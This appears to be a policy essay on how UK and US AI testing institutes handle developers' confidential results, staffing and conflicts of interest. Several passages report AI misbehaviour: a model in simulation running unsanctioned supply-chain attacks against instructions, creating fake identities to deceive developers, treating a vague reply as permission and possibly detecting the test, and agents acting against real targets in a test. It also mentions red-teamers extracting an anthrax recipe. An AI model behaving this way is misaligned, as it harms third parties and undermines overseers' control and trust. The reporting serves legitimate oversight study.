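Anthropic had already published the most important fact about Mythos Preview, that it was a large advance in hacking. The model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and risks, also had a chapter on cybersecurity. A fair estimate of what AISI gave away has to leave out anything competitors could have learned from Anthropic or from other public tests.

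| Subject | What outsiders could learn elsewhere | What AISI added |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | Anthropic had announced a major advance | Independent confirmation, with 73% on expert challenges and the first completion of The Last Ones |
| Size of the lead | Comparisons on public benchmarks | Several developers' models on the same range, with 22 steps against 16 for the next best |
| Effect of compute | The general pattern, from AISI's work in March | A curve for Mythos Preview that was still rising at 100 million tokens |
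| Weaknesses | Whatever Anthropic chose to disclose, including findings from its testers | An official account of the Cooling Tower failure and of how little the ranges resemble defended networks |
| Parity with GPT-5.5 | Sceptics pointed to similar scores on other cyber benchmarks | Three completions in ten for each model |
| Progress between checkpoints | Normally only the developer and its testers know | Six completions in ten, and the first success on Cooling Tower |

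The last row contains the information that a competitor would have found hardest to get. The results in the other rows mostly made existing claims more precise and credible. That credibility has some value to a competitor, since OpenAI might discount Anthropic's marketing but would have less reason to discount a government test. A foreign government deciding how hard to try to get access to the model would also prefer AISI's judgement to Anthropic's.

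AISI's figures contain nothing about training data, architecture or methods, so they don't reveal how to build the model. The RUSI report's medium rating for evaluation results therefore looks too high for the published Mythos scores.

### Arguments for and against naming the models

One argument for publishing named results is that a developer's own tests can't settle whether it is exaggerating. Anthropic had a commercial interest in appearing to have the most powerful model, and sceptics accused it of exaggerating. AISI's April report supported part of Anthropic's claim by calling the model a step up over earlier ones. But AISI couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, and for that reason the technology journalist Tom Quinn wrote that the threat Anthropic described was still an open question.

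Publishing the results also helps defenders. AISI used the April report to tell organisations to install security updates, control access and keep good logs. It pointed them to Cyber Essentials, a scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ. An official finding that a model has taken over a simulated company network gives a security manager a stronger argument for a bigger budget than a company's press release does. Allied governments can also use the findings, including those with no agreement to exchange confidential results.

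Press coverage can omit the warning's qualifications. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that AISI had estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, later revised to 4.7 months. AISI's estimate covered only the length of self-contained challenges that models could complete under a fixed budget.

Opponents of naming can argue that, of everything published, the ranking helps rivals and attackers most and defenders least. A hospital can patch its servers without knowing whether Anthropic or OpenAI is ahead, but a ransomware group choosing which company's accounts to steal needs to know. A developer can also learn from ranked results in which field it trails, and an official who wants a national company to catch up can see how far it has to go. It isn't known whether any rival changed its plans because of AISI's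 figures.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 used a less revealing format, summarising progress with lines that follow the best model so far. Such a line shows defenders how fast models are improving without ranking competitors, but it can't show whether a particular company is exaggerating. Readers may also still be able to tell whose model moved the line, because only a few companies build frontier models. If a line had jumped in April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, readers would have known which model was responsible.

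AISI's work on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, raises the same problem for states. It found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, an open-weight model with the abilities Mythos Preview had in April would have appeared between August and November 2026. Defenders could use that estimate as a deadline, and a foreign government could use it to judge how long it would have to wait for similar abilities without an American company's permission. The US institute has published its own comparisons of Chinese and American models, though an American order has since stopped its publications.

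### The September and December reports on GPT-6 Astra

AISI's next prominent results concerned how a model behaved as well as what it could do. In earlier incidents, AI systems taking cyber tests had attacked real computers outside the test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how the institute checked OpenAI's newest model for this behaviour before its public release. AISI used Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate the whole environment, so the model could not affect any real system. AISI also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt when nothing blocked it.

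A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people install. In the simulations, GPT-5.5 never completed one, while GPT-5.6 Sol did 6.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 29.2% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, but the model still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval.

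According to Help Net Security, AISI considers simulation awareness the main weakness of these results, because the model may have noticed the environment was fake and behaved differently. Based on the transcripts and the earlier incidents, AISI still thought it possible that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

These figures gave rivals little technical help. OpenAI had already published stronger evidence of what Astra could do. *Path to Astra* describes how the model built an attack that escaped a web browser's protections when the browser opened a file, and concludes that Astra had reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cyber risk. Irregular had also tested Astra, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on its easy real-world hacking tasks rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for Astra. AISI added evidence that Astra was more likely than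 its predecessors to attack things it shouldn't. That could embarrass OpenAI and help competitors' sales teams, but customers would also want to know it before giving the model access to their code.

In December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduced a harder range called Zero Energy. Its designers modelled likely threats, reviewed the network's security and did not deliberately plant a way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Eight months earlier, AISI hadn't been able to say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the new result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or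 that a model could evade a capable security team.

*OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, from the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, adds that GPT-6.2 Astra needed 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 in tokens. AISI had planned to use the range for several months. The price is arguably the detail in the coverage most useful to a criminal, because it shows that cost would not be an obstacle. Company directors can also learn from it that an attacker wouldn't need a state's resources. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public model had tighter safeguards and required extra checks for wider access to its cyber abilities.

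### What AISI keeps back

On its blog page, AISI promises to share "many of our tools, findings, and organisational updates", so some findings presumably stay private. The Mythos reports contain pass rates, charts and caveats, but no transcripts and no solutions to individual challenges. Pass rates are the main statistic AISI reports from pre-deployment tests, according to its *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which also lists their shortcomings. For example, two models with similar pass rates may behave very differently. The lack of detail makes it harder to judge a model's safety, but it protects the developer. A rival can read that Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, but not which tools it used, where it went wrong or how it recovered.

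AISI sometimes delays publishing its findings. Its February estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time was internal until the May report described it. In December, according to TRT Haber, the Prime Minister received the Zero Energy findings before he made a public statement about keeping AI under human control, and AISI published them the next day. Officials therefore know more than the companies' competitors and the public for some time.

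Neither Mythos report states whether Anthropic read a draft or gives a general rule for what AISI withholds. A developer review could catch a trade secret that AISI had not recognised. It could also let the company ask AISI to soften an unwelcome finding, and AISI would be in a weak position to refuse because it depends on the company's goodwill for access to the next model.

AISI's record suggests that companies can't simply block bad news. It published the Astra attack rates while OpenAI was still introducing the model to customers. It has also disclosed its own failures. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had run the test with open internet access and some safety filters disabled.

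## The US testing centre that sees models from five rival developers

AISI's Mythos reports let anyone compare Anthropic's model with OpenAI's. CAISI can make such comparisons in private, often before the models go on sale. Since May 2026 it has had testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These companies compete and hide their unreleased models from each other, so CAISI's staff can learn things about the industry that no developer knows. They may also use what they learn from one company's model when they test another's.

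### How CAISI reached five agreements

The US institute received test results on an American company's model before it had an agreement with any developer. It signed a partnership with its British counterpart in April 2024. Anthropic then gave the British institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before the model's June release, and the British institute shared its results with the US institute, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

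OpenAI and Anthropic signed their own memoranda of understanding with the US institute that August. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that such memoranda are not legally binding. SC Media quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that it was important for such testing to happen at the national level and that the US needed to continue to lead.

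The Trump administration renamed the institute in 2025 but kept its testing work. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced an agreement with AISI at the same time.

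The timing may have made a voluntary agreement look attractive. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that the announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering pre-clearance of new models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* named Anthropic's Mythos as the catalyst. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the three new agreements and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

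### What the public terms allow

NIST's announcement only outlines the terms. CAISI can evaluate models before and after release, and developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts on AI and national security. The agreements also support testing in classified environments.

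Classified testing could keep the government's most sensitive questions out of a company's ordinary logs. It could also make the results harder for the developer to use, since its staff may lack the clearance to see the questions or the reasons for a bad score. The announcement doesn't explain where the model runs during these tests. If the model runs inside a government facility, its weights have to be there too.

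The TRAINS arrangement lets more officials see a company's results. An expert on chemical weapons may spot a dangerous answer that a computer scientist would miss, but the expert also works for a department that may want to buy or restrict the model. NIST doesn't treat such sharing as a leak, because informing the rest of the government is one of the agreements' stated purposes.

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements. Some were on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. NIST didn't break the figure down by company or separate quick checks from thorough tests, so the total doesn't show how well CAISI knows any one developer's models.

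### What CAISI sees that no developer can

A developer can test a rival's public model, but not the rival's next model or a version with the safeguards removed. If several developers submit models to CAISI around the same time, it can rank them on the same tasks, with the same token budget, before any customer has used them. Each developer would know only its own model's score.

CAISI also has a rough idea of all five companies' release dates. Anthropic has said that both institutes had access to its systems at various stages of development, so testers may see how quickly a model improves between versions. Some of the models CAISI has on record may never be released to the public. Rivals would like to know if a company had built a strong model and decided not to sell it, because that could point to a safety problem or high running costs.

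Testers working with five developers also learn which elicitation methods suit which model. One model may do better when it writes a long plan first, and another when it makes many short attempts. Developers learn this about their own models and build the methods that work best into their products. CAISI's evaluators can see which methods work for which companies' models, including methods that work on every model.

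Finally, CAISI can find weaknesses that several models share. A company that discovers a jailbreak in its own model doesn't know whether its competitors' models have the same weakness. CAISI can try the attack on models from all five developers and warn those affected, which is probably the strongest safety argument for letting one body test them all. But the warnings could reveal information about a rival. If CAISI told xAI about a new attack shortly after testing a Google model, xAI might guess that the attack had first worked there.

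It isn't clear how much CAISI uses this position. Transformer reported that the accounts OpenAI published of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published of Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that CAISI found. The companies may have left out some of CAISI's findings, or CAISI may have reported them in a classified setting.

### How know-how can travel without a document

Suppose an evaluator at CAISI tests Firm A's model on 50 hacking challenges. With the centre's standard scaffold, the model solves 20. The evaluator reads the transcripts and notices that the model forgets earlier findings during long tasks. An engineer at Firm A mentions on a call that the model works better if it keeps a file of notes and rereads it before each step. The evaluator adds the notes file to the scaffold, and the model solves 29.

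Two months later, Firm B submits a model, and the evaluator tests it with both scaffolds.

| Model | Standard scaffold | Scaffold with notes file |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 20 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| Firm B | 22 of 50 | 31 of 50 |

CAISI has good reasons to use the better scaffold on Firm B's model. With the old one, it would miss nine challenges that the model can solve, and officials might underestimate the danger. It would also get the ranking wrong, because Firm A would seem to lead 29 to 22, whereas Firm B leads 31 to 29 when both models use the same scaffold.

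Firm B can now see the notes file because it appears in the prompts that reach Firm B's servers. The evaluator would probably also describe it in the report so that Firm B could reproduce the score. Firm B's engineers could add the idea to their own product the same week, without receiving any document from Firm A and perhaps without knowing that the idea came from there.

Firm A's loss depends on where the idea came from. If the evaluator thought of the notes file independently, Firm A has lost only a temporary advantage, but if Firm A's engineers found it through months of experiments, a competitor has received the result of their work. After testing models from five companies for a year, an evaluator may not remember where each idea came from. The risk to Firm A is greater for less obvious methods, since a notes file is a fairly obvious idea that Firm B might already have had.

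The risk is so far theoretical for AI testing. Charnock and colleagues, who raise it, list safeguards that other industries use, such as non-disclosure agreements, accounts that switch off automatically and a rule that evaluators see only what their role requires. Like the secrecy laws for officials, these would stop an evaluator from forwarding one developer's files but do little about what the evaluator remembers. Having different people test rival companies' models would help more but require a larger staff.

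### What research on shared auditors found

Financial auditors pose a similar problem, because companies have to show their accounts to an outside firm that may also audit their competitors. Aobdia (2015), in *Proprietary information spillovers and supplier choice*, found that rival companies were reluctant to share an auditor because they worried about information passing between them. After a merger brought Coca-Cola and PepsiCo under one auditor, Ernst & Young appears to have resigned from the PepsiCo audit at Coca-Cola's request.

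Rivals might use different auditors for other reasons, such as location or price. To separate these explanations, the dissertation *Sharing Suppliers and Information Spillovers* studied changes in the auditing industry that clients hadn't chosen, including large mergers and the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen. Rivals' reluctance to share an auditor remained and was more evident in concentrated industries. Frontier AI, with only a few companies at the top, is one. The dissertation also found evidence consistent with auditors passing some information from one client to another.

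Audit clients seem to worry more about leaks through individuals than through institutions. *Client concerns about information spillovers from sharing audit partners* (Kang, Lennox and Pandey, 2022) found that competitors were less likely to share an audit partner, the senior accountant who leads an audit, when they thought leaks would be more costly. The same concern didn't stop them from sharing an audit office. When companies weren't worried about leaks, sharing a partner could bring lower fees and fewer accounting errors.

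Other studies have looked for signs that the information helps the company that receives it. *Auditor Information Spillovers and Company Operating Performance* (Kleppe, 2020) found significant operational benefits for companies after they hired an auditor that a competitor had recently dismissed. *Common Auditors in the Supply Chain and Supplier's Performance* found that suppliers that shared an auditor with their customers were more profitable and collected payments faster. The effect was larger where the auditor had more opportunities to gather and transfer information. But suppliers and customers, unlike rivals, often want to share information.

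None of these studies directly observed an auditor passing on a secret. They infer leaks from hiring decisions and profits, which could have other causes. For example, a company that hires a competitor's old auditor might be changing its management or strategy at the same time. Kleppe noted that earlier evidence of auditors transferring operational information was sparse. The research is therefore good evidence that companies fear leaks through a shared auditor, but weaker evidence that the leaks happen.

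An AI evaluator usually has less to pass on about how a company works than an auditor does, because a test reveals little about training methods or costs. But an evaluator may learn more that engineers can use immediately, such as a better scaffold. A company can also replace an auditor it distrusts, whereas a developer that distrusts CAISI has no other American centre to choose. The developer might instead shorten the test, withhold the reduced-safeguard version or tell its engineers to say less on calls, and the number of signed agreements wouldn't reflect any of these changes.

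### The case for a single centre

If each developer had its own evaluator, differences in token budget alone could make the scores hard to compare. One centre can use the same tests and budgets for every model, and use what it learns from one model to avoid underestimating another's capabilities.

Expertise is scarce too. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warned that technical knowledge of advanced AI was concentrated in a few companies and that the government was still catching up. Transformer put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million and reported that AISI had almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. The US government already has trouble paying for one strong centre, so it could hardly staff five.

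With a single centre, fewer people also hold access keys and transcripts are stored in fewer places. TRAINS weakens this argument, because each agency that joins a test adds people who have seen the results. A single archive is also a more attractive target, because an intruder would find descriptions of five companies' unreleased models in one place.

The greater danger may come from officials who have permission to read the results. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. According to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of the same Associated Press story, critics feared that the White House could change or suppress findings in deference to the tech industry. Others thought the closer link could bring the centre more prominence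 and money. The link could also give the people who decide which companies get government contracts easier access to a private ranking of five companies' models.

Anthropic has particular reason to care who sees its test results. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026 after it refused to lower guardrails on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware. Two lawsuits were still unresolved when CAISI announced the renegotiated agreement in May. Tom's Hardware described the dispute as separate from the testing agreement, but CAISI also coordinates with the Pentagon, and the public terms don't bar CAISI from sharing a company's results with a department that the company is suing.

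Evidence from auditing suggests that a single centre with separate teams for competing companies would be better than several small centres, because clients more readily accept using the same audit office as a rival than having the same audit partner. CAISI may be too small to form separate teams.

### What nobody outside knows about confidentiality

NIST's announcements don't describe any confidentiality terms. They leave several practical questions open:

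- How long does CAISI keep a company's transcripts?
- May the same person test models from two competitors?
- Do evaluators from other agencies accept the same restrictions as CAISI's own staff?
- Does a developer learn which agencies have seen its results?

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a bill that the House Science Committee considered in June 2026, would give the centre a legal basis and protect the information that developers provide to it. The public couldn't obtain that information through freedom-of-information requests, the centre couldn't publish it without the developer's consent, and governments within the United States couldn't use it to regulate the developer's related activities.

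The protection would have gaps. The centre's director could publish any evaluation, and it's unclear from the text whether a test score counts as information the developer provided. The bill would require the director to consult the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and would allow information-sharing with similar institutes abroad, except in countries classed as foreign adversaries. The clause bars publication and regulatory use, so it wouldn't stop the centre from giving a developer's information to the Pentagon or AISI. It also has no rule about using know-how from one company's test in another's.

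Industry groups have objected more to compulsory audits than to voluntary testing. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a separate draft law, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require large developers to hire auditors licensed by CAISI. The auditors would check the developers twice a year and send the results to CAISI. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, said the draft's auditing and data-sharing requirements could put trade secrets and private records at risk, though the group supported the effort in general.

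By contrast, House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* lists the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, among the endorsers of the bill with the confidentiality clause. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought expanding CAISI in its current form could benefit the industry. By August 2026, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to América TeVé. OpenAI probably would not have done that if it expected CAISI to leak its secrets to competitors, although larger companies may also find testing easier to afford than smaller ones.

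That support may not last. CNAS expects voluntary information-sharing to become insufficient as companies have more to lose from transparency. A developer with a large lead has the most to lose from a test that shows others how it gained that lead, and its models are probably the ones the government most needs to test.

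## Who works at the testing institutes and how they are vetted

CAISI's staff can compare unreleased models from five rival companies, so each company has a reason to care who runs the centre and where that person used to work. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns as director. Burns was a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and, most recently, Anthropic. He reportedly held the job for only four days, although he had already given up his Anthropic equity.

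### The removal of Collin Burns

The government has said little about this on the record. A Commerce spokesman announced that the next director would be Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that an unnamed Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Mitchell also reported that Burns was still onboarding when the department chose Fall.

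All the reporting on the motive relies on unnamed sources. A Wall Street Journal story, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reported that Burns was days into leading the centre when the White House abruptly asked him to resign. Some officials thought the request stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a stronger claim from the Washington Post, that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked at Anthropic. These accounts disagree about whether Burns had really started the job and who made the decision. Commerce presumably knew where its candidate had last worked, so if the Post is right, the White House overruled a choice that the department had made knowing he came from Anthropic.

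A director with Burns's background raises three separate concerns: conflict of interest, loyalty and expertise. On conflict of interest, a US criminal statute bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, and Burns would have satisfied it by giving up his equity. Under a separate ethics rule, employees should normally stay out of matters involving a former employer for a year if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, unless the agency authorises the work. Commerce could therefore have kept Burns and let a deputy handle Anthropic's models, though this would have been awkward in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the model officials most wanted to understand.

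The reported objection was about political loyalty. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and some people in the White House apparently didn't want one of its former researchers running a federal testing centre. Burns couldn't have resolved that objection by selling shares or staying out of Anthropic's tests. A government that applied this objection consistently would have to revise its list of unacceptable employers after every dispute with a company.

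A competitor such as xAI might have objected that Burns could go easy on his former colleagues or reveal something about an unreleased Grok model. That is a reasonable worry about any director who comes from a developer, and the one most relevant to companies' secrets, but it isn't among the reported reasons for his removal.

The centre also lost expertise when Burns was removed, since he had worked at two of the five companies whose models it tests. Fall then stayed only three months. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official said in July that Fall's appointment had always been temporary, although in April the department had simply presented him as the next director. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, became acting director. He had been sworn in as head of NIST less than three weeks earlier.

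### Where the testers come from

The institutes face a milder version of the Burns problem each time they hire a technical expert. Many people who know how to get the best performance from a frontier model learned it at a company that builds one. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI has roughly 100 staff, drawn from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, so the American centre probably has about 30.

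AISI can't match what its staff could earn elsewhere. Apart from senior leaders, they earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. Even that salary depends on a large allowance on top of civil service base pay. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest- Red Team*, an advert for the team that attacks models' safeguards, lists the top figure as £74,605 in base salary plus a £70,395 "technical allowance". Some staff call their time at the institute a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. A tester who moves to a developer could earn several times as much, and developers know who the testers are because they work with them on every evaluation.

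Recruits from developers, academia and intelligence agencies pose different risks. Someone from a developer already knows that company's secrets and may return to it or join a rival. An academic is used to publishing, and AISI offers recruits the chance to publish and collaborate externally. Someone from an intelligence agency has already passed demanding checks and is probably the least likely to sell a company's information, but has former colleagues who might want to use the test results. AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously the chief AI officer of GCHQ, according to the UK government's *Adam Beaumont*. His vetting would do little to reassure a company that worries about its test results reaching British intelligence.

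Developers have one protection that doesn't depend on staff being trustworthy. The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained, so employees who leave can't take away training methods the institute never had. The exception is knowledge that recruits bring with them. A former OpenAI engineer at AISI may know a great deal about how OpenAI trains models, and colleagues who once worked at Google could learn some of it in conversation.

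### What British security clearance checks

Britain vets officials according to the sensitivity of the government material they will handle. UK government's *National security vetting* sets out several levels, each with more intrusive checks than the one below. These four matter most for AISI:

| Level | What it is mainly for | Checks added at this level | Formal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline standard (BPSS) | Anyone with access to government assets | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | Not a formal clearance |
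| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | Posts with, among other things, information valuable to terrorists | Security questionnaire, departmental records, spent convictions, the records of the Security Service (MI5) | After 10 years |
| Security Check (SC) | Frequent, uncontrolled access to SECRET material | Credit and financial history | After 10 years |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Frequent, uncontrolled access to TOP SECRET material | Full review of personal finances, a detailed interview, interviews with referees | After 7 years |

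Departments can review a clearance earlier if they see a reason to, and some contractors face shorter intervals.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, vetting requirements vary by role and some roles need no vetting. Red team members must meet the baseline standard, and the institute strongly prefers people eligible for a Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC). Only some red team posts require higher levels. The institute's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* advert requires Security Check (SC) clearance and a willingness to undergo Developed Vetting (DV).

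This makes more sense if the institute sets the level by how much government secret material a person will see, though it looks odd to a developer, because red-team members can access models before release and know which attacks defeat their safeguards. The definitions of SC and DV refer to SECRET and TOP SECRET assets and to people who could do the same degree of damage, but not to a company's losses. CTC fits the red team better, since its members hold material that terrorists would want. For example, the New York Times described four AISI experts using thousands of automated prompts to make a chatbot produce a step-by-step recipe for anthrax.

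Vetting also fits badly with the way AISI recruits. The institute can hire almost all nationalities into technical roles and sponsor their visas, but CTC and SC usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and DV usually requires ten. Xander Davies, the head of the red team, is an American who joined after Harvard. A researcher who moves from San Francisco to London will usually become eligible for clearance only after two years, which is around the time they leave if a "tour of duty" lasts about that long. Someone who does get SC on arrival would probably leave before the ten-year review.

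A strict nationality rule would exclude many of the people AISI needs. The American system is stricter. Federal agencies generally fill civil service posts with US citizens, and only citizens can normally hold a security clearance, so the classified testing that CAISI's agreements allow is largely closed to foreign experts. However, NIST has long hosted foreign guest researchers, who work in its laboratories without being federal employees. The citizenship requirement gives companies some reassurance about foreign espionage, but it does not address the risk that an American evaluator will move to an American competitor.

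### Shares and outside jobs

Vetting officers check finances mainly to find people who could be bribed or blackmailed. A credit check would reveal heavy debts, but it wouldn't necessarily show that someone's savings came from working at Anthropic or that they still owned shares in the company. Conflict-of-interest rules have to cover these ties.

The best-documented example is Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and early backer of Anthropic who co-founded AISI and became its chair. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, published by DSIT, the government department that houses the institute, describes the terms he agreed with the department's most senior civil servant when he took the post in June 2023. He would hold no investments directly related to the institute's work, would stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and would not share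 non-public information with his outside interests.

Four of Hogarth's holdings fell within the institute's field: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold the first three and arranged to receive no personal gain from the fourth. The department fixed the price of the shares he sold at their June 2023 value, so that he could not profit by delaying the sale if he saw a test showing that, for example, Anthropic's next model was far ahead.

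Hogarth gave up a large potential gain by selling his stake in Anthropic. The New York Times puts the company's value at about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and possibly $900 billion by mid-2026. That would be a 225-fold increase, although an early investor's stake would have grown by less because the company issued new shares.

Under the terms, Hogarth remained a general partner at Plural, an investment firm, but agreed to stay out of its decisions on companies in the institute's field. He could still hold a minor, passive interest in such companies through a collective fund. The promise not to share information is also harder to check than the sale of shares, because the department can see share transactions but can't listen to his private conversations.

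DSIT publishes registers of interests for members of its boards and committees and for people whom ministers appoint directly, according to its page of registers. The registers cover the people who oversee the testing but not the staff who run it, so a developer can't look up whether the person testing its model owns shares in a rival. Britain's civil service rules do require officials to declare to their department any shares whose value they could affect through their work, so a tester who owns OpenAI stock should have declared it.

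Even the published registers have had gaps. Matt Clifford, a venture capitalist, advised the prime minister on AI and chairs ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) listed him in January as vice chair of AISI's external advisory board. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* reported that his public register had omitted interests in several AI businesses and that the department had refused to publish a full list. The outlet later obtained the list through a freedom-of-information request and counted interests in almost 500 technology firms.

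Then Clifford took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to remain ARIA's chair. Anthropic said he would recuse himself from any matter involving the company, according to MLex's *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement a clear conflict of interest in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September to the AI minister. She asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing to Anthropic, "intentional or otherwise", and whether the government thought any conflict too serious for recusal to solve.

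Onwurah was asking about ARIA, and an adviser to AISI may never see an individual model's results, but her question about unintentional sharing also applies to testers. Recusal would keep Clifford from voting on a grant to Anthropic, but if he had learned as chair which of Anthropic's competitors had applied for money, or what they hoped to build with it, he would still know.

### What happens when testers leave

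Both countries restrict what officials can do after they leave, mainly to prevent lobbying. US law permanently bars former federal employees from representing a new employer before the government on a specific matter they worked on personally and substantially, but they can still take the job. A CAISI evaluator who tested Google's models could join OpenAI the following month and advise its engineers, as long as he or she kept the confidences covered by the Trade Secrets Act and by any agreement signed at the centre.

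Britain's business appointment rules address the problem more directly. Even quite junior civil servants need permission for a new job if they have seen commercially sensitive information about their future employer's competitors. This applies to nearly everyone at AISI who tests models and wants to join a developer. Their department can impose a waiting period or other conditions, but if it imposed long waits on all of them, it would soon have trouble recruiting, because the best candidates already take a large pay cut to come.

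One published decision gives a sense of how officials think about waiting periods. Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as prime minister, became a senior adviser to Anthropic after leaving office. The official *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* relied partly on the fourteen months since he last had access to government information, which made that information less likely to be current. The Cabinet Office also knew of nothing specific that would give Anthropic an unfair advantage. But the advisers said it was hard to show that everything he had learned was obsolete.

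A tester's knowledge of methods may stay valuable longer than their knowledge of scores. AISI estimates that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which would mean about eightfold growth in 14 months. A former tester's memory of a rival's score would be worth little by then. But a good way of attacking safeguards, or of setting up an agent so that it doesn't lose track of a long task, might work on several generations of models. A waiting period long enough to protect scores could therefore be too short to protect methods, and a company would usually learn more from the methods.

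### Theft, carelessness and memory

The best-documented insider theft of AI secrets took place at a company, Google. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined in 2019 and worked on its supercomputing data centres. US prosecutors showed that between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account, covering Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates them. According to the indictment, he pasted text from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. While still employed at Google, he was involved with two technology companies in China, one of which he founded. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets.

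Background checks at hiring would have been unlikely to stop Ding. He began copying files about three years after he joined Google, and prosecutors dated his dealings with the Chinese companies to 2022 and later. A security clearance is more likely than a hiring check to catch such a person if the employer repeats its reviews, requires staff to report outside work and monitors what leaves its network. The case is better evidence about Google's controls than about government testers, who have never had a company's chip designs. A thief at AISI or CAISI could steal transcripts, reports on safeguards and access keys.

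Checks on character and debt do little to prevent careless leaks, which need no motive. A researcher at an institute might publish a paper with test logs attached, forgetting that the logs include the internal name of a model the developer hasn't announced. A check of MI5's records would not have flagged that researcher. An institute can lower the risk by reviewing work before publication, automatically removing names from logs and limiting who can export files. These controls matter more at AISI because it allows home working and occasional remote work abroad, and its researchers share findings with developers, British officials and allied governments.

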